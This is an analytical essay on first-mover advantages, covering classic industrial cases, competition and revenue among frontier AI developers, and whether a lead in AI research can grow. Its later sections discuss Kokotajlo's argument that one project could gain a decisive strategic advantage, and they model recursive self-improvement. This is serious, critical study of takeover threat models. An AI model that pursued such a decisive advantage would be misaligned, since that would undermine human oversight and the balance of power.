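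An imitator that copies a product for 35 per cent less than it cost to invent can make a profit while the pioneer loses money. If a product costs $10 million to invent and $6.5 million to copy, and the pioneer and one imitator each earn $8 million from it before those costs, the imitator makes $1.5 million and the pioneer loses $2 million. To break even, the pioneer has to earn another $2 million before the imitator enters the market.

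Individual products differed widely from the averages. For about half of them, the imitator's cost was either below 40 per cent or above 90 per cent of the innovator's. About one in seven cost at least as much to copy as to invent, often because the innovator had specialised know-how that its patents did not disclose.

Patents gave limited protection. Rivals imitated 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years, and the firms estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of copying by 11 per cent. For prescription drugs the increase was about 30 per cent, because without a patent a rival could often analyse a new drug and quickly start making it.

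How long a pioneer has the market to itself also depends on when its rivals learn about its product. In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that rivals generally knew of a decision to develop a product within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product worked within about a year. Engineers are one channel for such information. Von Hippel points out in *The Sources of Innovation* (1988) that engineers often cannot find the know-how they need in publications, and that the people most likely to have it work for competitors.

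Suppose a product takes four years to develop and 70 per cent as long, or 34 months, to copy. A rival that starts when it hears of the pioneer's decision to develop the product, 12 to 18 months into the project, finishes 46 to 52 months after the project began, at about the same time as the pioneer. A rival that waits until it learns how the product works, a year after the launch, finishes almost four years behind. The first case is probably too favourable to the rival, because knowing what a competitor is trying to build is much less useful than knowing how the product works.

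Followers also began entering new markets much sooner over the twentieth century. In a study of 46 major product innovations, Rajshree Agarwal and Michael Gort (2001) found that the average time before a competitor entered fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

### Who profits from an invention

In a 1986 paper that he later revised as *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, the economist David Teece set out to explain why a firm often earns less from its own invention than its imitators do. He argued that the outcome depends mainly on how easy the invention is to copy and on who controls the complementary assets, meaning the other things a firm needs to sell it, such as factories, distribution, repair services or software.

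If an invention is hard to copy, the inventor can license it or take time to build the complementary assets needed to make and sell it, but the profits from an easily copied invention tend to go to whoever already controls those assets. Control matters most when the assets are specialised, because a firm can rent a general-purpose factory but may need years to build a trained sales force. It also matters more once the market has settled on a standard design, since firms then compete mainly on price and scale of production.

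Teece's main example of a pioneer that lost is EMI, a British company that made records and electronics. Its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield invented the CT scanner, which combines X-ray measurements into cross-sections of the body, and EMI began selling it in the United States in 1973. The scanner required far more training and servicing than hospitals' usual equipment, and EMI could not provide enough of either. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment, had service networks and could take an EMI scanner apart to see how it worked.

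General Electric began taking orders in 1976. By 1978 Technicare had overtaken EMI, and General Electric soon overtook Technicare. Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize in 1979, the same year EMI's losses forced it to accept a rescue by another company. New American rules had also made it harder for hospitals to buy scanners from 1977, but they shrank the market for every manufacturer, so they do not explain why EMI fell behind Technicare and General Electric.

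Universal Oil Products, an American research company, shows how an inventor can succeed without owning factories. It developed oil-refining processes and licensed them to others. Patents on chemical processes are fairly easy to enforce, and most such processes depend on a catalyst, a substance that speeds up the reaction. A licensee cannot work out how to make the catalyst by analysing it, because its key properties come from its physical structure. If the licensee breaks the contract, the inventor can stop supplying the catalyst, and the plant may have to close.

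A follower with the right complementary assets can overtake a first mover using only ordinary technology. IBM introduced its personal computer in 1981, six years after a small company called MITS sold the first one, and built it almost entirely from standard parts. IBM's reputation and access to shops persuaded other companies to write software for the machine, and by mid-1983 about 3,000 hardware and software products were available for it. But rivals could copy the machine, and much of the software also ran on their copies, so IBM lost its dominance in turn.

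Teece picked these cases to illustrate his theory, so they do not show how often it holds. Research on the machines that print patterns onto computer chips gives some independent support. Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor (2010) found that makers who were first with a new generation did badly if other suppliers had not yet solved problems with the masks and light-sensitive coatings the machines needed.

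### Slow and fast markets

Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla argued in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2005 that a pioneer's prospects depend on how fast the technology improves and how fast the market grows. Rapid improvement lets a follower enter with a better product, and rapid growth brings in customers who have no ties to the pioneer. A pioneer is therefore most likely to gain a lasting lead when both are slow, as with Scotch tape, an example from Cayenne Consulting, and least likely when both are fast. If only the market grows fast, a pioneer can still keep its lead if it has enough production and distribution to serve the new customers. If only the technology improves fast, it needs enough money to pay for years of research while sales are small.

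Mobile phones in Europe fit this account. A 2016 study by Jaime Gómez, Lanzolla and Juan Maicas found that the pioneers of second-generation networks had larger market shares and profits than their followers, and that both advantages disappeared when the third generation arrived. Personal computers, whose technology advanced quickly as sales grew quickly, also fit. MITS had a burst of sales after 1975 and then faded, while IBM shipped more than 500,000 machines between 1981 and the end of 1984.

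Netscape lost an early lead in web browsers. It released its browser in 1994, after Mosaic and others, and had about 80 per cent of the market in 1996. Microsoft entered in 1995, bundled its browser with Windows, and had more than 90 per cent by 2002. OpenAI's ChatGPT gained its early lead in a market that was changing at least as fast as the browser market had.

Money market funds, which invest in short-term debt, have little technology for a follower to improve on. They are easy to copy, but in a 1998 study by Richard Makadok, cited by Lieberman and Montgomery, the first fund of a given kind had an average market share of 29.2 per cent, the second 19.2 per cent and the third 5.7 per cent.

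Golder and Tellis's data only partly support the scheme. Pioneers failed in 67 per cent of durable-goods categories, where technology usually changes faster, and in 28 per cent of other categories, such as food and soap. But in each group, only 11 per cent of pioneers still led their markets. Slow technical change seems to help a pioneer survive, but there is no sign in the data that it helps the pioneer stay in front.

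A leader can also keep its position through rapid technical change. Samsung was first to market with several successive generations of DRAM, the main memory chips in computers. At the start of each generation it had a dominant share and little price competition, and it used the high profits from those months to develop the next one. It had needed a large amount of outside money to reach that position.

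## Small capability gaps and large revenue gaps among AI developers

Samsung had months to profit from each new generation of memory chips, but the best AI model usually keeps its lead for only a few weeks. Even so, some developers earn many times as much as others whose models score almost as well.

### How far apart the models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests of ability into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The top place on the index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader kept it for about seven weeks. Open-weight models reach the best model's score about four months later.

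*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) traces a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, back to 2022. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each led it for about a year. From about April 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro briefly took the lead. Since then the lead has changed more often, and most new leaders have scored only slightly higher than the last. The main exception was OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem before answering. It improved on earlier models by about as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

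GPT-4 scored 0.24 on this index and GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.08, but GPT-4 was not necessarily three times as good. Demirer and colleagues warn that the same increase in score may be worth more on one part of the scale than on another. Measuring a lead in time avoids this problem, although the result depends partly on when developers choose to release their models.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports, using Epoch's data, that Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in the 2025 sample and American organisations released 68. China therefore has many developers working near the frontier, but these counts do not show how far its best model is behind the best American one.

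### What the developers earn

AI companies often announce a run rate, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) collects the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published when they raised money.

| Announcement | Revenue, yearly pace | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2025 | over $5 billion | $183 billion |
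| Anthropic, February 2026 | $14 billion | $380 billion |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | about $24 billion | $852 billion |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | over $47 billion | $965 billion |

Nobody has audited these run rates, and the two companies may count revenue differently. If a cloud provider sells $100 of access to a model and keeps $20, one developer might report $100 and another $80.

Anthropic's run rate in May was about twice OpenAI's in March, but Anthropic's grew 3.4-fold between the February and May announcements, doubling in less than two months. If that growth was steady, Anthropic's run rate in March was between $20 billion and $26 billion, about the same as OpenAI's.

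Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing in October 2026 gives its actual revenue, which was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). American rules require audited accounts for the full years, but half-year figures are usually unaudited. Second-quarter revenue was $11.56 billion, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). That is about $46 billion a year, close to the run rate announced in May.

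Google and Meta earn money from AI largely inside bigger businesses such as advertising, so their model revenue is hard to compare. The analyst Azeem Azhar estimated in excessreturnspod's *Full Transcript* that customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026. Anthropic's revenue in that year was about $19.7 billion, or 18 per cent of that spending. The share is rough, partly because some of the spending went to companies that resell Anthropic's models inside their own products.

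### Tokens and dollars

Usage and revenue can give opposite pictures of the market. OpenRouter lets software developers send requests to hundreds of models, and it publishes how many tokens, the fragments of text AI developers charge for, each model processes. Akimitsu reports that in July 2026 Chinese open-weight models processed about 66 per cent of these tokens and American developers' models 33 per cent. The largest provider had 19 per cent, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index was 1,149, about the same as for nine equal firms.

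Akimitsu also gives an index of about 490 for 2025, equivalent to about 20 equal developers. This index is based on the number of frontier models each organisation released, so a model with no paying customers counts as much as one that earns billions.

Price explains much of the difference between a model's share of tokens and its share of revenue. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones with the same test score. If every American model on OpenRouter cost ten times as much per token as every Chinese one, the Chinese models would earn only 17 per cent of the revenue from two-thirds of the tokens.

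OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) put its total revenue at just over $200,000 a day in April 2025, or about $73 million a year. Anthropic took in more than 60 times as much that year. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young companies that build apps, and many of them probably chose it because it makes prices easy to compare. Its figures exclude ChatGPT app users and companies that buy directly from a developer.

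Customers can move quickly when switching is easy. Open-weight models from all countries had less than 30 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens throughout 2025, but by July 2026 Chinese ones alone had more than twice that share.

### What customers do when a better model appears

Fradkin studied three model releases in early 2025, using daily OpenRouter figures for 249 models. Customers adopted each new model quickly, and its usage levelled off within a few weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usage of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell immediately, but usage of rival models did not visibly change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash soon overtook comparable cheap models without reducing their usage. Usage of Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew quickly, with no clear loss to other models, although Google was offering it free with limits on use.

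Rivals did not lose usage each time, as they would have if customers always moved to the best model at a given price. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also kept more users than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it cost $3 per million input tokens, compared with $1.25 for Gemini, and solved 60 per cent of the tasks in one coding test, compared with Gemini's 73 per cent. Customers may have valued qualities the test did not measure, or their coding tools may have worked better with Claude.

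OpenRouter's traffic grew about fivefold in those three months, so a rival could have lost customers to the new model and still had stable usage. A large app joining the service in the same week as a release would also distort the comparison.

Demirer and colleagues extended the study to all of 2025 and added company records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. On OpenRouter, the most used model typically stayed on top for only a few months. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in the year. The ten leading models at the end of the year held only 20 per cent of the market four months earlier, and none existed ten months earlier.

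In the Azure records, the proportion of companies using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to 50 per cent in mid-2025. But most of these companies still put over 90 per cent of their usage into one model, which suggests that they were trying out alternatives. Such limited use of other models does little to keep developers' market shares even, though it makes a later switch easier. The figures may also overstate competition between developers, because a company that uses two OpenAI models counts as using more than one model.

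### Falling prices

The price of matching the best models of 2023 fell roughly a thousandfold within about two years, according to Demirer and colleagues. Yet the average price customers paid per token hardly changed in 2025, because they moved to better models. The 2026 journal version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, reports that the token-weighted median score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. A developer can therefore keep its price only by continually improving its models.

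Cutting prices raises an AI seller's usage much more than its revenue. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open-weight model, which separates the effect of price from that of quality, and found that a 10 per cent price cut increased usage by slightly more than 10 per cent. If such a cut increases usage by 12 per cent, revenue rises by only about 1 per cent, and the seller has to pay for the extra computing. These are short-run estimates, and lasting price cuts may attract more new uses. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found a weaker response, with a 10 per cent lower price associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more usage. But it compared different models, and expensive models tend to be better, which hides part of the effect of price.

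### Paying more for the best model

Closed models cost ten times as much as open-weight models with the same test score. This price gap resembles a superstar's premium, but the amplification formula cannot describe it because the performance ratio is 1.

Competition between sellers is a better explanation of the price gap. Only the creator and its partners can sell a closed model, whereas anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight one. In late 2025, at least ten companies offered each of 14 open-weight models on OpenRouter, which pushes the price towards the cost of running them. Open-weight models were a tenth of the price of closed ones but still had under 30 per cent of the tokens that year, so many customers must have valued something about the closed models that the tests do not measure, such as reliability.

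Demand for the best model also depends on the task. Programmers on OpenRouter mostly used models nearly as capable as the best available, while people using it for translation or role-play chose much weaker ones. On both OpenRouter and Azure, even the model at the 90th percentile of usage scored well below the best available. A developer with a small lead can therefore charge more for difficult work such as coding but has little advantage where a cheaper model is good enough.

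### Computing capacity and training costs

Because every answer uses computing power, the leader can serve only as many customers as its computers allow. Suppose customers want 100 units of work, the best model's work is worth $12 a unit to them and its rivals' work $10, and any model costs $5 a unit to run. Competition keeps the rivals' price at $5, so the leader can charge almost $7. With enough computers, it serves everyone and makes nearly $200 after running costs. With computers for only 40 units, it makes nearly $80, and its rivals do 60 per cent of the work.

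Developers must book capacity before they know how much customers will use. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) cites a tally that puts Anthropic's agreements for chips, data centres and computing power at up to $807 billion over the coming decade, although some are conditional. Peterson cites at least $518 billion, about 80 per cent of which Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. These contracts let a leader serve more of the market, but they could become a heavy burden if customers move to a rival.

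Training costs favour large sellers because a developer pays them once, however many customers it has. From the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure grew 3.8-fold and its revenue 14-fold, so the spending fell from 201 to 55 per cent of revenue. This could be because a large part of the cost is fixed, although lower running costs per answer would have the same effect.

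Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, worked out how much a developer should spend on training. They assume that the highest price customers will pay rises with a model's quality q in proportion to

(1 − q^(−γ)) / γ

where γ sets how quickly extra quality loses its value. As γ approaches 0, each doubling of quality adds the same fixed amount to the price. At γ = −1, the price rises in a straight line with quality. Hao and Merrill found that developers spend more than is profitable if γ is 0, and that current spending makes sense only if γ is about −0.77. Doubling the quality of an already good model would then raise the price by about 70 per cent.

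So customers would have to keep paying almost proportionally more for better models. The calculation also assumes a developer with no competitors. With rivals only weeks behind, a developer has less time to earn back its training costs, so the real requirement is probably stricter.

### Does user data tip the market?

A popular model produces more records of what users ask and which answers they accept, and its developer can use these records for training. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, argue that this feedback can tip the market to one company. In their model, a developer's stock of useful data D changes at the rate

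dD/dt = ηQ − μD

Here Q is the developer's usage, η is the amount of useful data each unit of usage produces, and μ is the rate at which old data lose their value. The ratio η/μ measures the strength of the feedback. Zhang and Zhang simulated four developers, one of which started with 10 per cent more data than the others. When the ratio was below about 1.5, this lead faded and the market stayed evenly divided. Above that, the lead grew until the leader had the whole market.

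Whether the real market is above the threshold depends on η and μ, which Zhang and Zhang did not measure. They set the ratio at 1.2 in their main scenario to keep it below the threshold. They then varied the main assumptions by up to 20 per cent to check their results, but this raises the ratio only to 1.44, so the check provides little evidence about tipping.

Some of the simulation's other results are hard to reconcile with each other. When the leader stops doing research, its market share reportedly falls by 23 per cent a year and drops from 25 per cent to almost nothing within three years. At that rate, it would still have about 12 per cent after three years.

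OpenAI's history is also evidence against strong feedback from data. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, gave the company many conversations early on, yet competitors matched its models by about April 2024. Feedback could still be strong in a narrower field such as coding, where a developer can often see whether a program written by its model works.

### Distribution

Businesses can buy Claude from Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, while only Google sells its Gemini models. Wide distribution may have helped Anthropic, but none of these demand studies separates the effect of distribution from that of quality.

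Defaults probably matter more to consumers than to businesses. Many people in the search experiment kept the engine that the researchers set for them, and an assistant built into a phone or browser may benefit in the same way. This effect would not show up in studies of business purchases.

### How long ChatGPT's head start lasted

OpenAI led in test scores for about 17 months after ChatGPT's release, and it led Anthropic in revenue for more than three years, until about spring 2026. Its head start in customers lasted roughly two years longer than its technical lead but did not prevent Anthropic, which had almost no revenue in 2023, from catching up.

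Anthropic did this without having to win over ChatGPT's users, because it sells mainly to businesses, which pay according to how much they use its models. In September 2026 it had more than 11,900 customers worth at least $100,000 a year, up from about 950 a year earlier. Existing customers spent about nine times as much as they had the year before, so much of the growth came from companies already using Claude.

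Investors valued OpenAI and Anthropic about equally in October 2026. OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.43 trillion, Peterson reports. Some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026).

Such prices make sense only if both companies stay profitable for a long time. Peterson calculated that the valuations from spring 2026 would require yearly revenue of $1.32 trillion at OpenAI and $1.47 trillion at Anthropic after ten years, if investors want a return of 15 per cent a year and a quarter of revenue eventually becomes free cash. About three-quarters of the companies' value would come from cash earned after those ten years. If investors want only 10 per cent a year and 40 per cent of revenue becomes free cash, the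 required revenues fall to $347 billion and $386 billion.

Anthropic's lead may not last longer than OpenAI's did. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the company's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, though he expects it to pick up again. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, and Peterson cites reports that many of its large customers have no long-term contracts.

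## Whether a lead in AI research grows or shrinks

OpenAI's technical lead after ChatGPT lasted about 17 months, while people did nearly all the work of improving AI models. If AI systems take over much of that work, progress may speed up. A lead of a few months could then grow into a large gap in ability or close sooner than before, depending mostly on whether the follower speeds up at the same time as the leader or later.

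### What four months are worth

A developer four months ahead of its rival is twice as able if AI ability doubles every four months, and 16 times as able if it doubles every month. Solving the earlier time-lead formula for the ratio gives

ability ratio = 2^(time lead / doubling time)

The factor of 16 is correct only if the follower speeds up four months after the leader. Suppose both double their ability every four months, and the leader is four months ahead, so it is twice as capable. The leader then reaches a level at which its own models let it double its ability every month. If the follower speeds up when it reaches the same level four months later, the leader has doubled four times in the meantime and the follower once, so the ratio rises from 2 to 16 and stays there. If the follower speeds up on the same day as the leader, the ratio stays at 2 and the time lead falls to one month.

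| Follower speeds up after | Ability ratio afterwards | Time lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 2.0 | 1 month |
| 1 month | 3.4 | 1.75 months |
| 2 months | 5.7 | 2.5 months |
| 4 months | 16 | 4 months |

A follower could speed up its research early on by buying access to the leader's models, unless the leader keeps its best models to itself.

### Growth that keeps accelerating

After a single change of pace, both developers grow exponentially again and the ratio between them is constant. If every improvement shortens the wait for the next one, the ratio keeps growing. Suppose that each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so that the first takes four months, the next two, and the next one. By this rule infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. For a follower on the same path, four months behind, the ratio is

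1 + 4 / (months until the leader reaches its limit)

| Time until the leader's limit | Leader's ability relative to the follower's |
|---|---|
| 40 months | 1.1 |
| 12 months | 1.3 |
| 4 months | 2 |
| 1 month | 5 |
| 1 week | about 18 |

No real quantity becomes infinite, so the growth must eventually slow, for example when the leader runs out of computers for testing its ideas. If both developers face the same ceiling, the follower reaches it four months after the leader and the gap disappears. A very large gap could therefore last only a short time.

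When growth is slower than exponential, the ratio between two developers' abilities shrinks even if the time lead between them stays the same. If ability rises by the same amount every month, a developer with 12 months of progress is 1.5 times as able as one with 8 months. Three years later they have 48 and 44 months of progress, and the ratio is 1.09.

### Kokotajlo's argument and its flaw

Many people who expect gradual progress think that no single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, because its rivals would always be close behind. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one could. He accepted the prediction of Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

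Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough for such a conquest.

A project could build such a lead by keeping its ideas secret. Every project can use all published ideas as well as its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets has the best technology, even if the rest of the world discovers far more ideas. Kokotajlo did not expect leaks to speed up as much as research, because leaks would still depend largely on human spies and employees. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive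 advantage at 30 per cent or more.

In his scenario the leader's advantage narrows to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But at 10 to 100 times the speed of that period, six months equal only 5 to 50 years, so the lead would reach his 30-year threshold only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

Christiano objected that progress in AI comes mostly from computing power, energy, data and other software, and much less from insights that a few people could keep secret. He also expected a project that kept its technology to itself to fall behind. Companies pay to use one another's private technology and fund their research by selling their own, so a project that sold nothing would have less money for computers than its competitors. But he accepted that a major world power could pull ahead and win a war.

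Kokotajlo replied that investors or governments can support a project for years. Developers can also sell a product without revealing how they made it, as they now do with closed models. The objection about money is therefore weaker than it looked in 2019, but the one about computing power still applies.

Kokotajlo later found a more damaging error himself. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead counted in ideas with a lead counted in time. A lead of 30 ideas equals three years if the follower gains 10 ideas a year, but only 0.3 years if it gains 100 a year.

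If every project kept all its ideas secret, and found new ones in proportion to those it had, the leader would stay the same amount of time ahead. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars that accelerate up a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public sources, those ideas act like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance then grows only slightly, and the time between the cars shrinks a great deal.

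Suppose that after the speed-up each project gains 90 public ideas a year and the leader finds another 10 of its own. Even if the follower finds nothing itself, a three-year lead now requires 270 secret ideas. A leader that starts with 30 would need 24 years to find the other 240.

Correcting the error undermines the conclusion because it cancels the benefit of moving faster. Before a tenfold speed-up, a three-year lead is a tenth of the 30 years that Kokotajlo thought necessary for a decisive advantage. Afterwards, the lead is 0.3 years and the threshold is three years, so the leader is no closer to reaching it.

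He did not rule out the possibility. He thought it would probably be enough for a single company to do 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He gave no calculation for that figure, but it rightly shifts the argument to how much of the leader's progress its rivals can share.

### How rivals close the gap

Publication has spread some of the most important ideas in AI. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. People also carry know-how between companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and they could bring experience that had never been published.

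Theft can transfer code or a model's parameters in one step, but the thief must still understand what it has taken and have enough computers to use it. That may be slow if research advances week by week.

A rival can also learn from a model that it can only query. In a method called distillation, it sends the model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This works only on models that the leader has made available, and it copies a model's behaviour without revealing how the leader will build the next one. Distillation therefore does more to help a rival get close than to help it overtake.

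Cheaper computing helps a follower even if it has no contact with the leader. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation and better algorithms make each unit of it 2.8 times as effective. A fixed budget therefore buys 3.9 times as much effective computing each year as the year before. If the leader spends ten times as much on a training run as the follower can afford, the follower can match that run about 20 months later without raising its budget.

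Developers can slow some of these channels by keeping quiet. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, examine how much AI was speeding up its research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this by saying that publishing the causes "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He also gave commercial reasons. Anthropic evidently thinks its methods are worth copying. This gives some support to Kokotajlo's picture of companies that go quiet, but it does not show how long the methods will stay secret.

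### Diminishing returns to computing

Gundlach and his co-authors argue that models will converge even if the richest developers go on raising their spending faster than everyone else. They start from a measured relationship between the computation C used in training and a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The loss cannot fall below 1.7 with any amount of computing. Each doubling of computing cuts the part above 1.7 by about 10 per cent, so halving that part takes almost 90 times as much computing.

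"Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth" compares a leader that raises its training budget 3.6-fold every year with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000. Both benefit equally from cheaper chips and better algorithms. The table is calculated from the paper's formula and starts when $1,000 could still pay for the best model.

| Years | Leader's budget relative to the follower's | Difference in loss | Ratio of losses above the floor | Time lead |
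|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 0.9 years |
| 3 | 46 | 0.20 | 1.8 | 2.8 years |
| 6 | about 2,000 | 0.17 | 3.3 | 5.6 years |
| 10 | about 340,000 | 0.09 | 7.2 | 9.3 years |

The difference in loss peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks, which is the convergence the paper's title refers to. With an older study's exponent of 0.057 instead of 0.155, the difference peaks after roughly a decade.

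In the other two columns, the lead grows throughout. After ten years, the follower has 7.2 times as much avoidable loss as the leader and needs more than nine years to reach the leader's present level. Someone who asks a model simple questions might notice only the small difference in loss, but someone who gives it long tasks, where errors accumulate, may care more about the ratio. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found that the leader kept its advantage for longer when they modelled tasks with several steps that must all succeed.

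They acknowledge two further weaknesses. Their formula describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, but developers increasingly train models on the results of the models' own attempts at a task, which changes what the models learn. They also note that small differences in loss may matter a great deal when models compete directly, and compare this to running races.

The assumption that both sides get the same algorithms matters most for the dispute about hoarding. If the follower got only the cheaper chips, the difference in loss after ten years would be 0.49 instead of 0.09. A later paper led by Gundlach also suggests that better algorithms favour large developers, raising efficiency about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the biggest models but 1.5-fold at small scale.

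The evidence from actual models is mixed. On one set of test scores, models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had nearly caught up with the best. But when models were compared by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training cost, the gap seemed constant or widening. Cheap models may therefore be catching up mainly because running a good model costs less each year, which helps customers more than it helps a developer trying to reach the front.

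### AI systems that do AI research

The gap could widen if a developer's models speed up its own research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out when such feedback would keep progress accelerating even without more researchers or more computers.

Their test has three parts, which they estimate with the Epoch Capabilities Index:

1. More research effort improves algorithms. Both have grown about threefold a year, so they assume that doubling the effort doubles the efficiency of the algorithms in the long run.
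2. Better algorithms make models more able. Doubling their efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
3. More able models add to research effort. The loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points are enough to double the effort again, which requires a gain of about 15 per cent per point.

Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive in spring 2026, after a rise of about 16 points since early 2025. That is a gain of about 9 per cent per point, so 4.5 points would raise research effort by roughly half instead of doubling it. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the feedback further below the threshold. But they also expect the gain per point to be rising. Two of the paper's nine authors, writing for METR (2026), called the calibration very loose and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

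The threshold also determines whether a lead grows or shrinks. Above it, growth speeds up as ability rises, so a fixed lead in time becomes an ever larger ratio of ability between the leader and its rival. Below it, growth slows unless developers add people and chips, and the ratio between two equally equipped developers falls. Real developers keep adding people and chips, so their progress can speed up even when the feedback is too weak to speed it up alone.

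The paper mentions that small gaps in skill between developers could grow into large gaps in power, but it does not model this, because its equations describe the progress of one system at a time.

Feedback can also start and then fade. Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process needed no computing at all, overall efficiency would at most double. Anthropic had met a similar limit in programming by June 2026. Claude wrote so much code that human review had become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Better algorithms may also be useful only on larger computers, which a developer cannot get just by having better ideas.

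How long a better model takes to affect research also matters. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this delay, along with the strength of the feedback and the rising difficulty of further progress. A long delay gives followers more time to respond, even when the feedback is strong enough to cause runaway improvement.

In a longer feedback loop, better AI can raise income, which pays for more research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulated an economy with full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere. Its growth became explosive within six years. The simulation shows what such a loop could do if that automation arrived, but it gives little evidence about when that will happen.

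*Lossy self-improvement*, a sceptical article in the newsletter Interconnects, predicts that models will become central to AI development, but that waste and repetition will increase as developers add more agents and computers. Progress would then look closer to a straight line than to an exponential, and a fixed time lead would be worth less every year.

### Measurements inside the companies

Public tests show that AI models can do a growing share of research work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems reproduced the results of about 20 per cent of the papers in one test in 2024 and were close to the maximum score fifteen months later. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the previous year's models.

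OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often the company's agents finish research tasks alone. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing code to run finished models, and the paper still describes people as central to the work.

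The best evidence on overall speed is METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR compared the growth of Anthropic's test scores before and after October 2025 and estimated that the pace had risen 1.9-fold (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it saw no significant bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

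Before this study, outsiders had no good evidence of a sustained doubling of pace. The study doesn't settle whether one has occurred, because the interval includes much smaller increases. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI.

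Much of the acceleration is visible only in models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone who looks only at public models could see one jump in spring 2026 and an otherwise unchanged pace. Rivals can buy access to Anthropic's public models but not to the internal ones that now help its researchers.

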